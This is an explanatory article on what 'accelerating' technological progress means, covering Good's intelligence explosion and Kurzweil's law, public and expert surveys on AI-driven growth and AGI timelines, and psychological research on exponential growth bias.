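# Public and expert beliefs about whether technological progress accelerates

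## What it means for technological progress to accelerate

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do with a given amount of labour, materials and money. People have claimed for more than a century that this progress is accelerating. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some have also made the bolder claim that machines that design better machines could make progress speed up sharply. Many people, including specialists, doubt one or both claims. People disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "accelerating" to mean several different things.

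### Three claims under one word

The weakest claim is that technology improves by a larger amount each year. A stronger claim is that the growth rate, the proportional change per year, rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The strongest claim adds that this happens because better technology speeds up the making of better technology, a feedback loop that could raise the growth rate for a long time before reaching a limit.

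Suppose some measure of technology is at 100 today. Here are three ways it might grow over a century, each adding 2 in the first year.

| Path | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Added in the last year | Growth rate in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus 2 every year | 120 | 200 | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |
| A steady 2% a year | 122 | 269 | about 725 | 14 | 2% |
| A rate climbing evenly from 2% to 4% | 123 | about 340 | about 1,900 | about 74 | 4% |

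If a measure starts at 100 and gains 2 every year, its proportional growth slows, so the first doubling takes 50 years and the next takes 100. If it grows at a steady 2% a year, it doubles every 35 years. If the growth rate rises from 2% to 4%, the doubling time falls from 35 years to about 18.

On the steady 2% path, the yearly gain rises from 2 units to 14 over a hundred years, while the growth rate stays the same. One person can therefore call progress exponential and another can deny that it is speeding up, and both are right. People add to the confusion by using "exponential" to mean "very fast", when the word means only that the growth rate is constant. From here on, "acceleration" means a rising growth rate, so larger yearly gains alone do not count.

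A high growth rate can produce spectacular gains even if it stays constant. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker gives the example of a bank account that starts with one dollar and doubles daily, a constant growth rate of 100% a day. On the third day the account holds $4, while a friend who earns a dollar a day has $3. On the eleventh day the account holds over $1,000 and the friend has $11, and on the thirty-first the account holds more than a billion dollars.

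The table also shows that a short record can't reliably distinguish the three paths. After ten years they stand at 120, 122 and 123, differences small enough for ordinary measurement error to hide. A blog post at Econlib (2005) raised this problem for forecasts of explosive growth: how would anyone know that the economy was on such a path before it was nearly there?

A feedback loop makes growth accelerate only if it is strong enough to raise the growth rate. Compound interest is a feedback loop, since interest earns interest, but its growth rate is constant. If the growth rate instead doubled every time the level doubled, starting from 2% a year at a level of 100, growth would be hyperbolic and the equation would reach infinity after 50 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so something must stop the process, and the serious disagreement is over how far it would run first. Growth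 models can show how strong a loop must be for each outcome.

### What people measure

Economists mostly measure technological progress by income per head or by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital used. Engineers use the price-performance of computing, roughly how many calculations a dollar buys. AI researchers use test scores or the length of task that a system can complete.

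These measures can diverge. Growth in the whole economy is an average across sectors, so if a sector that makes up 5% of output raised its productivity growth from 10% to 20% a year, overall growth would rise by about half a percentage point. Income per head also depends on schooling, investment and the share of people in work, so it can rise for a while without any new technology.

The scales of some AI measures make acceleration hard to judge. A test score cannot pass 100%, so it has to flatten near the top however fast the systems improve. An index with an arbitrary zero has no meaningful percentage growth, so we can only check whether it gains more points per year than it used to. Task length has a true zero and can double, which makes it easier to compare with the curves above.

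Even within one industry, the answer can depend on the measure. Whether Moore's law has ended, for example, depends on whether it refers to the number of transistors on a chip or the cost of each one. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number was doubling every year, and ten years later he revised this to every two years. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer and Intel board member, told Becker that the number in the most advanced systems is still doubling about every two years, but that the cost per transistor, the other trend Moore described, has risen in the latest generations.

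Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold, doubling roughly every two years. Economists at Stanford and MIT, whom Becker cites, found that research effort had to grow eighteen-fold over those years to keep up that pace. The number of transistors added each year rose steeply, the growth rate stayed level, and the growth obtained per unit of research fell to about an eighteenth of its initial level. Becker concludes that Moore's law is a case of diminishing returns, which is correct for a fixed amount of research. The growth rate held up because the industry increased its research effort by about 7% a year.

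### Origins of the claim

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration in 1904, in a chapter of that name. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. One could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic in 1905, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. Adams called this acceleration, although doubling every ten years is a constant growth rate of about 7% a year.

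Adams also supposed a slower doubling in the eighteenth century, every 25 or 50 years. That would make the later rise a true acceleration, though he admitted he was guessing. He wrote that fifty years before his own time, scientists had taken for granted that the pace could not last, and that men who grew up expecting the "stationary period" of the economist John Stuart Mill had died still expecting it.

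Others made similar remarks over the next decades. The architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London in 1910 that the pace of development had immensely accelerated within fifty years. He also said that knowledge was widening in a geometric ratio, which is again growth at a constant rate. Winston Churchill wrote in *Fifty Years Hence* (1931) that the speed of change was constantly quickening, and that most people were only dimly conscious of it. The designer Buckminster Fuller coined the word "ephemeralization" in 1938 for the trend of doing more with less. To illustrate how knowledge was speeding up, he published a chart in 1946 of when chemists had discovered each element. All three men based their claims on past progress, not on the prospect of thinking machines.

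### Good's intelligence explosion

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of a speed-up driven by machines to the 1940s. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that there is a critical level of complexity for automata, or self-operating machines. An automaton below that level can build only things simpler than itself, while each one above it could build others more complex than itself, in a process that could become "explosive". In 1959, the British statistician I. J. Good used the word "explosion" for machines that design better machines.

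The version that people still cite comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. It argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

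The early steps follow from the definition, or nearly so, but the explosion does not, because it requires each machine to find the next improvement faster than its predecessor found the last one, even if improvements get harder to find. In Becker's example, humans take thirty years to build the first machine, and a better one would take the same people sixty. The first machine might do those sixty years of work in a year, or in a few days. The difficulty doubles while the speed of work rises at least sixtyfold, so the process accelerates. If the difficulty instead rose a hundredfold with every generation and the speed only tenfold, each generation would take ten times as long as the one before. The machines would still be improving themselves, but more and more slowly.

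Good's argument leaves both numbers open and implies less than its reputation suggests. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats Good's recursion as the core meaning of "singularity", whether or not the machines also think faster and faster or any quantity grows toward infinity. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that even this rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported well enough.

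### Kurzweil's law and the "intuitive linear" view

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea that all technology accelerates. He named his "law of accelerating returns" in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and explained it at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He argues that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. He adds that success attracts more money and people, which creates a second layer of growth. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth method in a century of computing, and expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but the larger trend to continue.

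Kurzweil also attributed people's doubts to an "intuitive linear" view, which he said most forecasters hold. They assume that progress will continue at its recent pace, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line and recent experience dominates memory. As an example, he described a Nobel laureate who said on a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the current pace, but said that this much progress would take only 25. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that people readily agree that change is accelerating but don't apply this when they forecast. Psychologists have tested people's intuitions about growth in experiments.

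Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade counts at twice the 2001 pace, the next at four times, and so on, the century contains 20 years of progress, then 40, then 80, for a total of 20,460. With a smooth doubling, the total is nearer 15,000. If "rate of progress" means the yearly increase in some measured quantity, constant growth of about 7% a year is enough to double it every decade, as in Adams's coal curve. On this definition, the growth rate doesn't have to rise to reach Kurzweil's total, so an economist who thinks growth is steady could accept it.

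Kurzweil also made the stronger claim that the growth rate itself rises. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001. Those are growth rates of about 26%, 41% and 100% a year, so this is acceleration in the strict sense, at least in one technology. He wrote that growth rates would become extraordinarily large but stay finite.

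Kurzweil's evidence for technology in general is weaker than his evidence for computing. It consists of milestones, from the first cells to the personal computer, that arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. Becker objects that any list drawn up from memory will show this pattern, because people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past. Kurzweil's list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railroad, none of which fits his pattern. He found the same trend in lists from fifteen other sources, but their compilers were all looking back from roughly the same date, so those lists are open to the same objection. The computing series is less vulnerable to it, because speed per dollar is a measurement and does not depend on which inventions seem important.

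### Past acceleration and a future loop

Kurzweil treated machine intelligence as the continuation of a long-running trend. In his entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that technology will continue to accelerate once it takes full control of its own progression. This combines the historical claim that progress has been speeding up with the conditional claim that progress could speed up if AI systems did the work of AI research.

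Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, distinguished accelerating progress from the creation of superhuman intelligence in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Von Neumann had once spoken to a friend about technology's ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge wrote that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence central to the singularity. In a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise listed "accelerating change" and the "intelligence explosion" as separate schools of thought.

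The claims that technological progress has accelerated and that it will explode can each be true without the other. Vinge described a future without an explosion, in which computer hardware improves for decades and then levels off because nobody manages to automate the design work that further gains require. The past acceleration would still have happened. Growth could also have been steady for a century, with human researchers doing all the work, and then explode once machines could do that work and people could copy the machines at will.

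A flat growth rate is therefore strong evidence against Kurzweil's reading of history but only weak evidence against Good's argument. Likewise, even a sound chart of past milestones cannot show that machines would improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Both claims, however, depend on how hard new ideas are to find. The chip industry needed eighteen times the research effort to maintain a constant rate of growth, and if ideas keep getting harder to find at anything like that pace, machine researchers will also need increasing effort to sustain the same rate of progress.

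## What the public and experts say about the pace of progress

Few surveys cover whether the growth rate of technology is rising. Most cover related questions, such as how fast the economy will grow, when machines will match people, or how likely AI research is to speed itself up. A respondent can be sceptical about one of these and not the others.

### The public expects ordinary growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups about the American economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers who work on AI, the general public, and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The median forecast in every group was a mild acceleration, with gross domestic product growing 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically project 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7%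 over the long run. Growth of 2.5% rather than 2.0% would shorten the economy's doubling time from 35 years to 28.

The public expects less progress in AI than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the public's predictions with those of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The experts thought generative AI might assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public put the figure at 10%. The median expert in turn expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

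Attitudes to technology are a poor guide to such forecasts. Portfolio also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years. These figures measure how welcome AI is, and a person can dislike AI whether they expect its effects to be large or small.

People who complain that technology changes too fast may still forecast ordinary growth. Even at a constant growth rate, the absolute gains get larger each year. The strain of keeping up also depends on how often people must change their habits, which growth rates don't measure. Someone who has just had to learn a new phone and a new way of filing taxes can sincerely call the pace too fast and still expect GDP growth of 2.5%.

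### Economists doubt the effect on growth

To find out where people disagree, Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI capability for 2030, asked how likely each was, and then asked how the economy would perform in each case.

In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They outperform every freelance software engineer and paralegal, robots can help in any home or factory, and autonomous AI researchers finish years of research in months or days. A capability counts only if an AI system matches the cost and reliability of people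 today. The scenarios do not specify how quickly firms and governments adopt these systems.

The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, economists forecast GDP growth of 3.5% by 2050, and the experts as a whole forecast about 4%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of the decline.

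A rise in GDP growth from 2% to 4% a year is an acceleration, but the United States grew at such rates in the decades after the Second World War. Output per worker would grow somewhat faster than GDP, because a fall in labor force participation from 62% to 55% would by itself reduce annual GDP growth by about half a percentage point until 2050. Even so, a tenfold speed-up from today's 2% would mean growth of 20% a year, and the median expert expects far less than that.

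The 3.5% forecast is surprising because the rapid scenario assumes that AI could do years of research in days. Economists who gave this answer doubted that output would rise to match. Economists explained why their main forecasts stayed near the trend by citing adoption lags, an ageing population, government policy, infrastructure bottlenecks and the slow spread of earlier general-purpose technologies. Most of these obstacles could persist in the rapid scenario too. But 2050 is twenty years after the scenario's AI systems would exist, so slow adoption explains the forecast only if it is very slow, or if something else also holds growth down.

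Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Their views on how fast AI would improve mattered less. In a hypothetical example, two people both expect 4% growth in the rapid scenario and 2% otherwise. One gives that scenario a 20% chance and the other 60%, so their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 3.2%. A third person who agrees with the first, except for expecting 20% growth in the rapid scenario, forecasts 5.6%.

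Economists' answers also varied much more under the rapid scenario than in their main forecasts, so 3.5% is the middle of a wide range. The published estimates that Karger and colleagues cite vary at least as much. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that realistic near-term adoption of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In the same year, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour.

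### AI researchers split over the feedback loop

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question, reproduced in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), asked how likely they thought it was that an argument about a feedback loop was "broadly correct". According to the argument, if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will accelerate technological progress, including further progress in AI. The argument adds that in less than five years, this loop "could" make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster", or more than ten times as fast.

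In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 299 researchers rated how likely the argument was to be correct. Of these, 9% answered quite likely (a probability above 80%), 20% likely, 24% about even, 24% unlikely and 23% quite unlikely (20% or less). In total, 47% found it unlikely and 29% found it likely. The median answer was "about even" in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, although OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the last two.

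The word "could" makes the argument easier to accept, since it requires only a possibility, but the numbers make it harder. A researcher who expects a fivefold speed-up, or a tenfold one over fifteen years, has to reject the argument as stated, so an answer of "unlikely" doesn't necessarily mean that the respondent rejects the feedback loop itself.

Answers to a companion question support this reading. AI Impacts told 298 other researchers to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how likely it was that this would dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, "e.g. by a factor of ten". The median answer was 20% within two years of such machines first existing and 80% within thirty years. Another 282 researchers estimated the chance of machines vastly better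 than people at all professions, with medians of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the idea substantial credence. That is a fair summary of views on an explosion within a few years, but the median researcher did expect a dramatic speed-up over three decades. The 80% figure can't be explained by participants taking "rate" to mean the size of yearly gains. At a steady 2% a year, those gains become only 1.8 times as large in thirty years, so a tenfold increase would require the growth rate itself to rise.

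The median AI researcher thus seems far less sceptical than the median economist. Differences between the questions could explain part of the gap, since machines that can do every task go beyond the rapid scenario, and technology can improve in ways that GDP doesn't measure. But it is hard to see how technology could improve ten times as fast for long while the economy grew less than twice as fast as before. Either one group is badly wrong, or the two have very different ideas of how technological improvement affects output.

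The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters judged whether AI could triple the pace of progress, compressing the six years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into two. They gave this an 18% chance if AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. The forecasters were more sceptical than the AI researchers who were asked about a tenfold speed-up, but succeeding at month-long projects is a much weaker condition than doing nearly all research and development.

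AI Impacts also asked researchers whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time there. In 2023, 60% said the second half and 17% the first, compared with 67% and 10% in 2016. Grace and colleagues read this as a sign that AI progress has accelerated over the respondents' careers. It is weak evidence for a rising growth rate, because people remember recent advances better, which was also Becker's objection to Kurzweil's milestones, and because "faster" can mean larger yearly steps. Researchers can perceive a speed-up without expecting an explosion, since most reported faster progress but fewer than a third found the explosion argument likely.

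### The dates have moved closer

The tenfold argument starts from AI systems that already do nearly all research. Someone who thinks such systems are decades away can accept the argument and still consider it irrelevant until then. AI Impacts' respondents have come to expect them sooner. The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues report the forecasts made up to 2023, and Portfolio reports those from December 2024, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

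| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task stayed near 2060 at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate survey of 296 researchers in 2019 also gave 2060. The AI Impacts date then moved thirteen years closer between 2022 and 2023, and the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a "moving horizon" in older predictions, which tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever people made them. The AI Impacts series has not followed that pattern so far, since the wait began well above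 that range and has shrunk much faster than time has passed.

Researchers' forecasts for particular jobs changed less consistently. In 2022 and 2023 they expected machines to replace surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople later than respondents had in 2016. They moved the date for AI researchers earlier, and that is the only occupation on the list whose automation would feed back into AI progress itself.

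These are the views of the researchers who chose to answer. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The latest answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

People who work on the dangers of AI expect capable systems sooner. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and the study of threats to human survival estimated when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their median answer was 2033. People who expect such AI soon have more reason to take up this work, so the figure can't be taken to represent the views of AI researchers in general.

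### How the question changes the answer

The largest discrepancy in these surveys is between the answers to two questions rather than between groups of respondents. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Yet AI Impacts' respondents have predicted that machines will be able to do every occupation 56 to 104 years after they can do every task. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain this. They note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, including one that asked respondents to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over, which may have made them think of the hardest cases.

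Forecasts also depend on the answer format. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents to name the years in which the chance of human-level machines would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of such machines within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. This difference is larger than the thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

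Dates from different surveys can therefore differ even when respondents hold the same views. Comparisons between editions of the same survey are more reliable, since AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical and combined the two formats each time. Even the longer wait in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

A 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percent, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Format can have such a large effect on estimates of very small probabilities because it is hard to choose between 5% and 0.00001% by feel. A new format could not change the median on the tenfold question nearly as much, because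 those answers range across the whole scale and the median is about even.

Careless summaries can also distort a result. In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, much like those in Karger's study, and asked what percentage of the panelists would later pick each one as the best match for reality. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which the institute first presented as the experts' probabilities. But an expected share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain that she will win. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which now give 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Karger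 and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for probabilities.

Even in the survey's "slow" scenario, which has the least progress of any option, AI can do half of all day-long freelance software jobs. Someone who expects AI to stall before that point has no better option than "slow", so the survey can't distinguish that person from someone who expects steady improvement.

### Which step each group doubts

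Hardly any researchers rule out capable AI altogether. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 3.9% said nobody will ever build AGI, 22.3% said it already exists, and just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, and it defines AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is looser than AI Impacts' standard of every task. Doubts about capable AI are mostly about whether it will come soon, and the public doubts the pace of AI progress more than experts do.

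Doubt about economic growth is more widespread and extends across professions. Employees of AI companies, economists and the public all gave a median growth forecast of 2.5%, so unfamiliarity with AI can't fully explain the doubt. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within each group than between the groups.

AI researchers disagree mainly about the feedback loop's strength and speed. Only 2.9% of respondents in the Cybernews poll said that AI systems will never improve themselves with little human help, and 26.2% said that they already do. Even if they do, progress won't necessarily accelerate, since the loop may be too weak. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, who agreed in their predictions up to the point where AI systems develop AI autonomously, but disagreed about what happens after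 it.

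## Why people extend growth in a straight line

Kurzweil blamed people's doubts about progress on an "intuitive linear" view of the future. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a similar habit called exponential growth bias, in which people underestimate exponential growth by treating it as closer to a straight line than it is. Teichman and Zamir (2022) describe evidence of the bias from many settings and populations. If it also affects how people think about technology, some may doubt forecasts of rapid progress because they underestimate how much growth a constant rate produces over time.

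### The first experiments

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists W. A. Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria asked people to forecast pollution that was growing exponentially. People guessed much too low, whether they saw the figures in a table or in a graph. A quantity that multiplies by c in each period multiplies by c^t over t periods, but in Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, people respond roughly as if it multiplied by c^(βt), where β is less than 1, times a constant that scales the whole curve. Ignoring that constant, if β is one half, people treat 40 years of 10% annual growth as if it were 20 years, and expect a sevenfold increase instead of a 45-fold one.

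The older research calls for some caution. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) judges a seminal study of how people extrapolate exponential growth to be seriously flawed, although researchers cite it more and more. Hamann adds that the case shows how easily even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics. Evidence for the bias must also come from newer experiments, and there are many.

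People are good at extending straight lines. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots. The participants' answers for linear trends were precise and largely unbiased. Jeffrey Zacks, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, points out that most physical processes, such as snow piling up or a spill spreading, grow linearly or speed up only slowly. A habit of extending lines therefore works well in daily life.

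Exponential growth also looks harmless at first. In *The dangers of allowing exponential growth*, the mathematician Yates (2021) warned about this in epidemics. If a disease starts with one person on day 1 and the number of people infected doubles every day, it has reached less than 1% of the world's population on day 27 and everyone a week later.

### How large the error gets

Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, found several faults in the 1975 formula. It implies that people get even the first year wrong, before any interest has compounded. It also can't describe someone who ignores compounding altogether, as about a third of Levy and Tasoff's participants did.

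Their replacement has one parameter, α, which measures how accurately a person perceives growth. The person acts as if only a share α of the interest goes on earning interest, while the rest sits in an account that never grows. At a growth rate i over T periods, the person expects the starting amount to multiply by

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

If α is 1, the second term disappears and the answer is correct. If α is 0, the formula reduces to 1 + iT, a straight line. After one period, the formula gives 1 + i for any α, so errors start only in the second period. The table shows what the formula gives for several rates and spans.

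| Growth | True multiple | Perceived if α = 0.5 | Perceived if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year for 40 years | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 10% a year for 10 years | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 10% a year for 40 years | 45 | 9 | 5 |
| 50% a year for 20 years | 3,325 | 92 | 11 |
| 50% a year for 40 years | 11 million | 7,500 | 21 |

The error from ignoring compounding increases with both the growth rate and the length of the forecast. At 2% a year, about the growth rate of the American economy, a person who ignores compounding completely will underestimate the total after 40 years by less than a fifth. At 50% a year, the estimate will be too low by a factor of about half a million. Exponential growth bias therefore distorts forecasts of computing or AI far more than forecasts of ordinary economic growth, where it has little effect.

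The formula also covers things that shrink. An asset that loses 10% a year keeps 59% of its value after five years, but someone who ignores compounding subtracts 10 points five times and expects 50%. Levy and Tasoff found that people make this kind of mistake, which suggests that they neglect compounding, since people who played down every change would expect more than 59% to remain.

Levy and Tasoff then estimated α in a representative sample of Americans. They paid participants for accuracy and let them use calculators or ask friends. The median α was 0.53, about a third of participants had an α of 0, and 96% were below 1. To someone with an α of 0.53, a 45-fold increase looks like a tenfold one. Older and better-educated people did no better. People with a higher α had saved more money, even after adjustment for income and education. The error therefore probably isn't confined to quizzes,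 although this correlation doesn't show that it causes people to save less.

Some people get this wrong even when they can use a calculator. Those who don't realize that their answer is far off have little reason to check it. In a separate laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff asked people how much they would pay for the right answer to each question. Participants' errors cost them $13.94 on average, but they offered only $5.76.

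### Guessing at six growth rates

In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a dissertation on how people judge progress in AI, Meikle (2018) tested how the error changes with the growth rate. Each of 455 people imagined putting $1 in a bank at one of six rates of return. They read the balance after each of the first few years, then guessed what it would be after 20 and 40 years without calculating.

| Yearly return | True balance after 20 years | Share who guessed too low | True balance after 40 years | Share who guessed too low |
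|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 99% | $5.8 sextillion | 99% |
| 500% | $3.7 quadrillion | 99% | $13 nonillion | 95% |

At 10% over 20 years, the share who guessed too low was not clearly different from half. At the highest rates, the true balance is so large that almost any number a person would think of is too low, so those rows are weak evidence of how people reason. The 50% row is more informative. Over 40 years, everyone guessed too low, and Meikle's reported median error implies a median guess of about $135, compared with $21 for a straight line. The median guess therefore included some compounding, but it was too low by a factor of about 80,000. In Levy and Tasoff's formula, it corresponds to an α of about 0.25.

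### What people made of the pandemic

In March 2020, when the rapid growth of COVID-19 was in the news every day, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the country's total number of cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The averaged guesses formed almost a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they hadn't simply thought the outbreak was small. Expecting growth to slow wouldn't explain the error either, because the questions were about the past.

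Conservatives made the error more strongly than liberals. Lammers and colleagues link this to President Trump's remarks playing down the virus. If they are right, people's estimates of a trend depend on what they hear about it as well as on how they calculate.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, studied 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease and guessed how many it would have 30 days later. Those who read that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median guess of 15,000. The correct answer is about a million, while straight-line growth would give 8,600.

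Other students read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. Their median guess was 256,000, and the share who guessed too low fell from 90% to 67%. Doubling times probably help because they make the calculation easier. Thirty days contain ten doublings, which a person can work out in their head, whereas few people can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power that way.

Schonger and Sele also asked how long it would take to reach a million cases. The median guess was 30 days, which was correct, for both descriptions of growth. Only 21% of the students who read the doubling time overestimated how long it would take. People who can't picture how large something will become may still have a fair idea of when it will reach a given size.

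### Which corrections help

Breaking a forecast into steps can more than double people's estimates. Lammers and colleagues told participants the current number of American coronavirus cases and that it doubled every three days, then asked them to estimate the number 15 days later. People who first wrote down four intermediate estimates, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number.

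Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this experiment with 124 German students and found a difference of 142%. They also told the helped group to double the number every three days, so those students got the method as well as the steps. When they reanalysed the American data, they concluded that 10–15% of participants had probably answered carelessly. Many of those participants gave absurdly high numbers from the first step on, which would distort the averages. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since it also appeared among the German students.

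Warning people about the bias helps less. In another study by Lammers and colleagues, some participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that American cases were doubling every three days. The warning removed only part of the error in their guesses. Schonger and Sele cite studies in which longer lessons on exponential growth partly reduced the bias and others in which they had almost no effect.

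People can know about the bias and still show it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports that 83% of the students who worked with growth rates believed that most others had guessed too low. But 90% of them had guessed too low themselves, so at least about seven in ten made the mistake they saw in others. The students gave their opinion of others after making their own guesses, so it is unclear how many had the bias in mind when they guessed. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review, notes that people with advanced training in mathematics also make the error.

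Graphs help only if they suit the task. In Levy and Tasoff's study, showing people a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate made no difference. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so a constant growth rate appears as a straight line, which people extend well. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found that people forecast epidemics much more accurately from logarithmic graphs than from ordinary ones.

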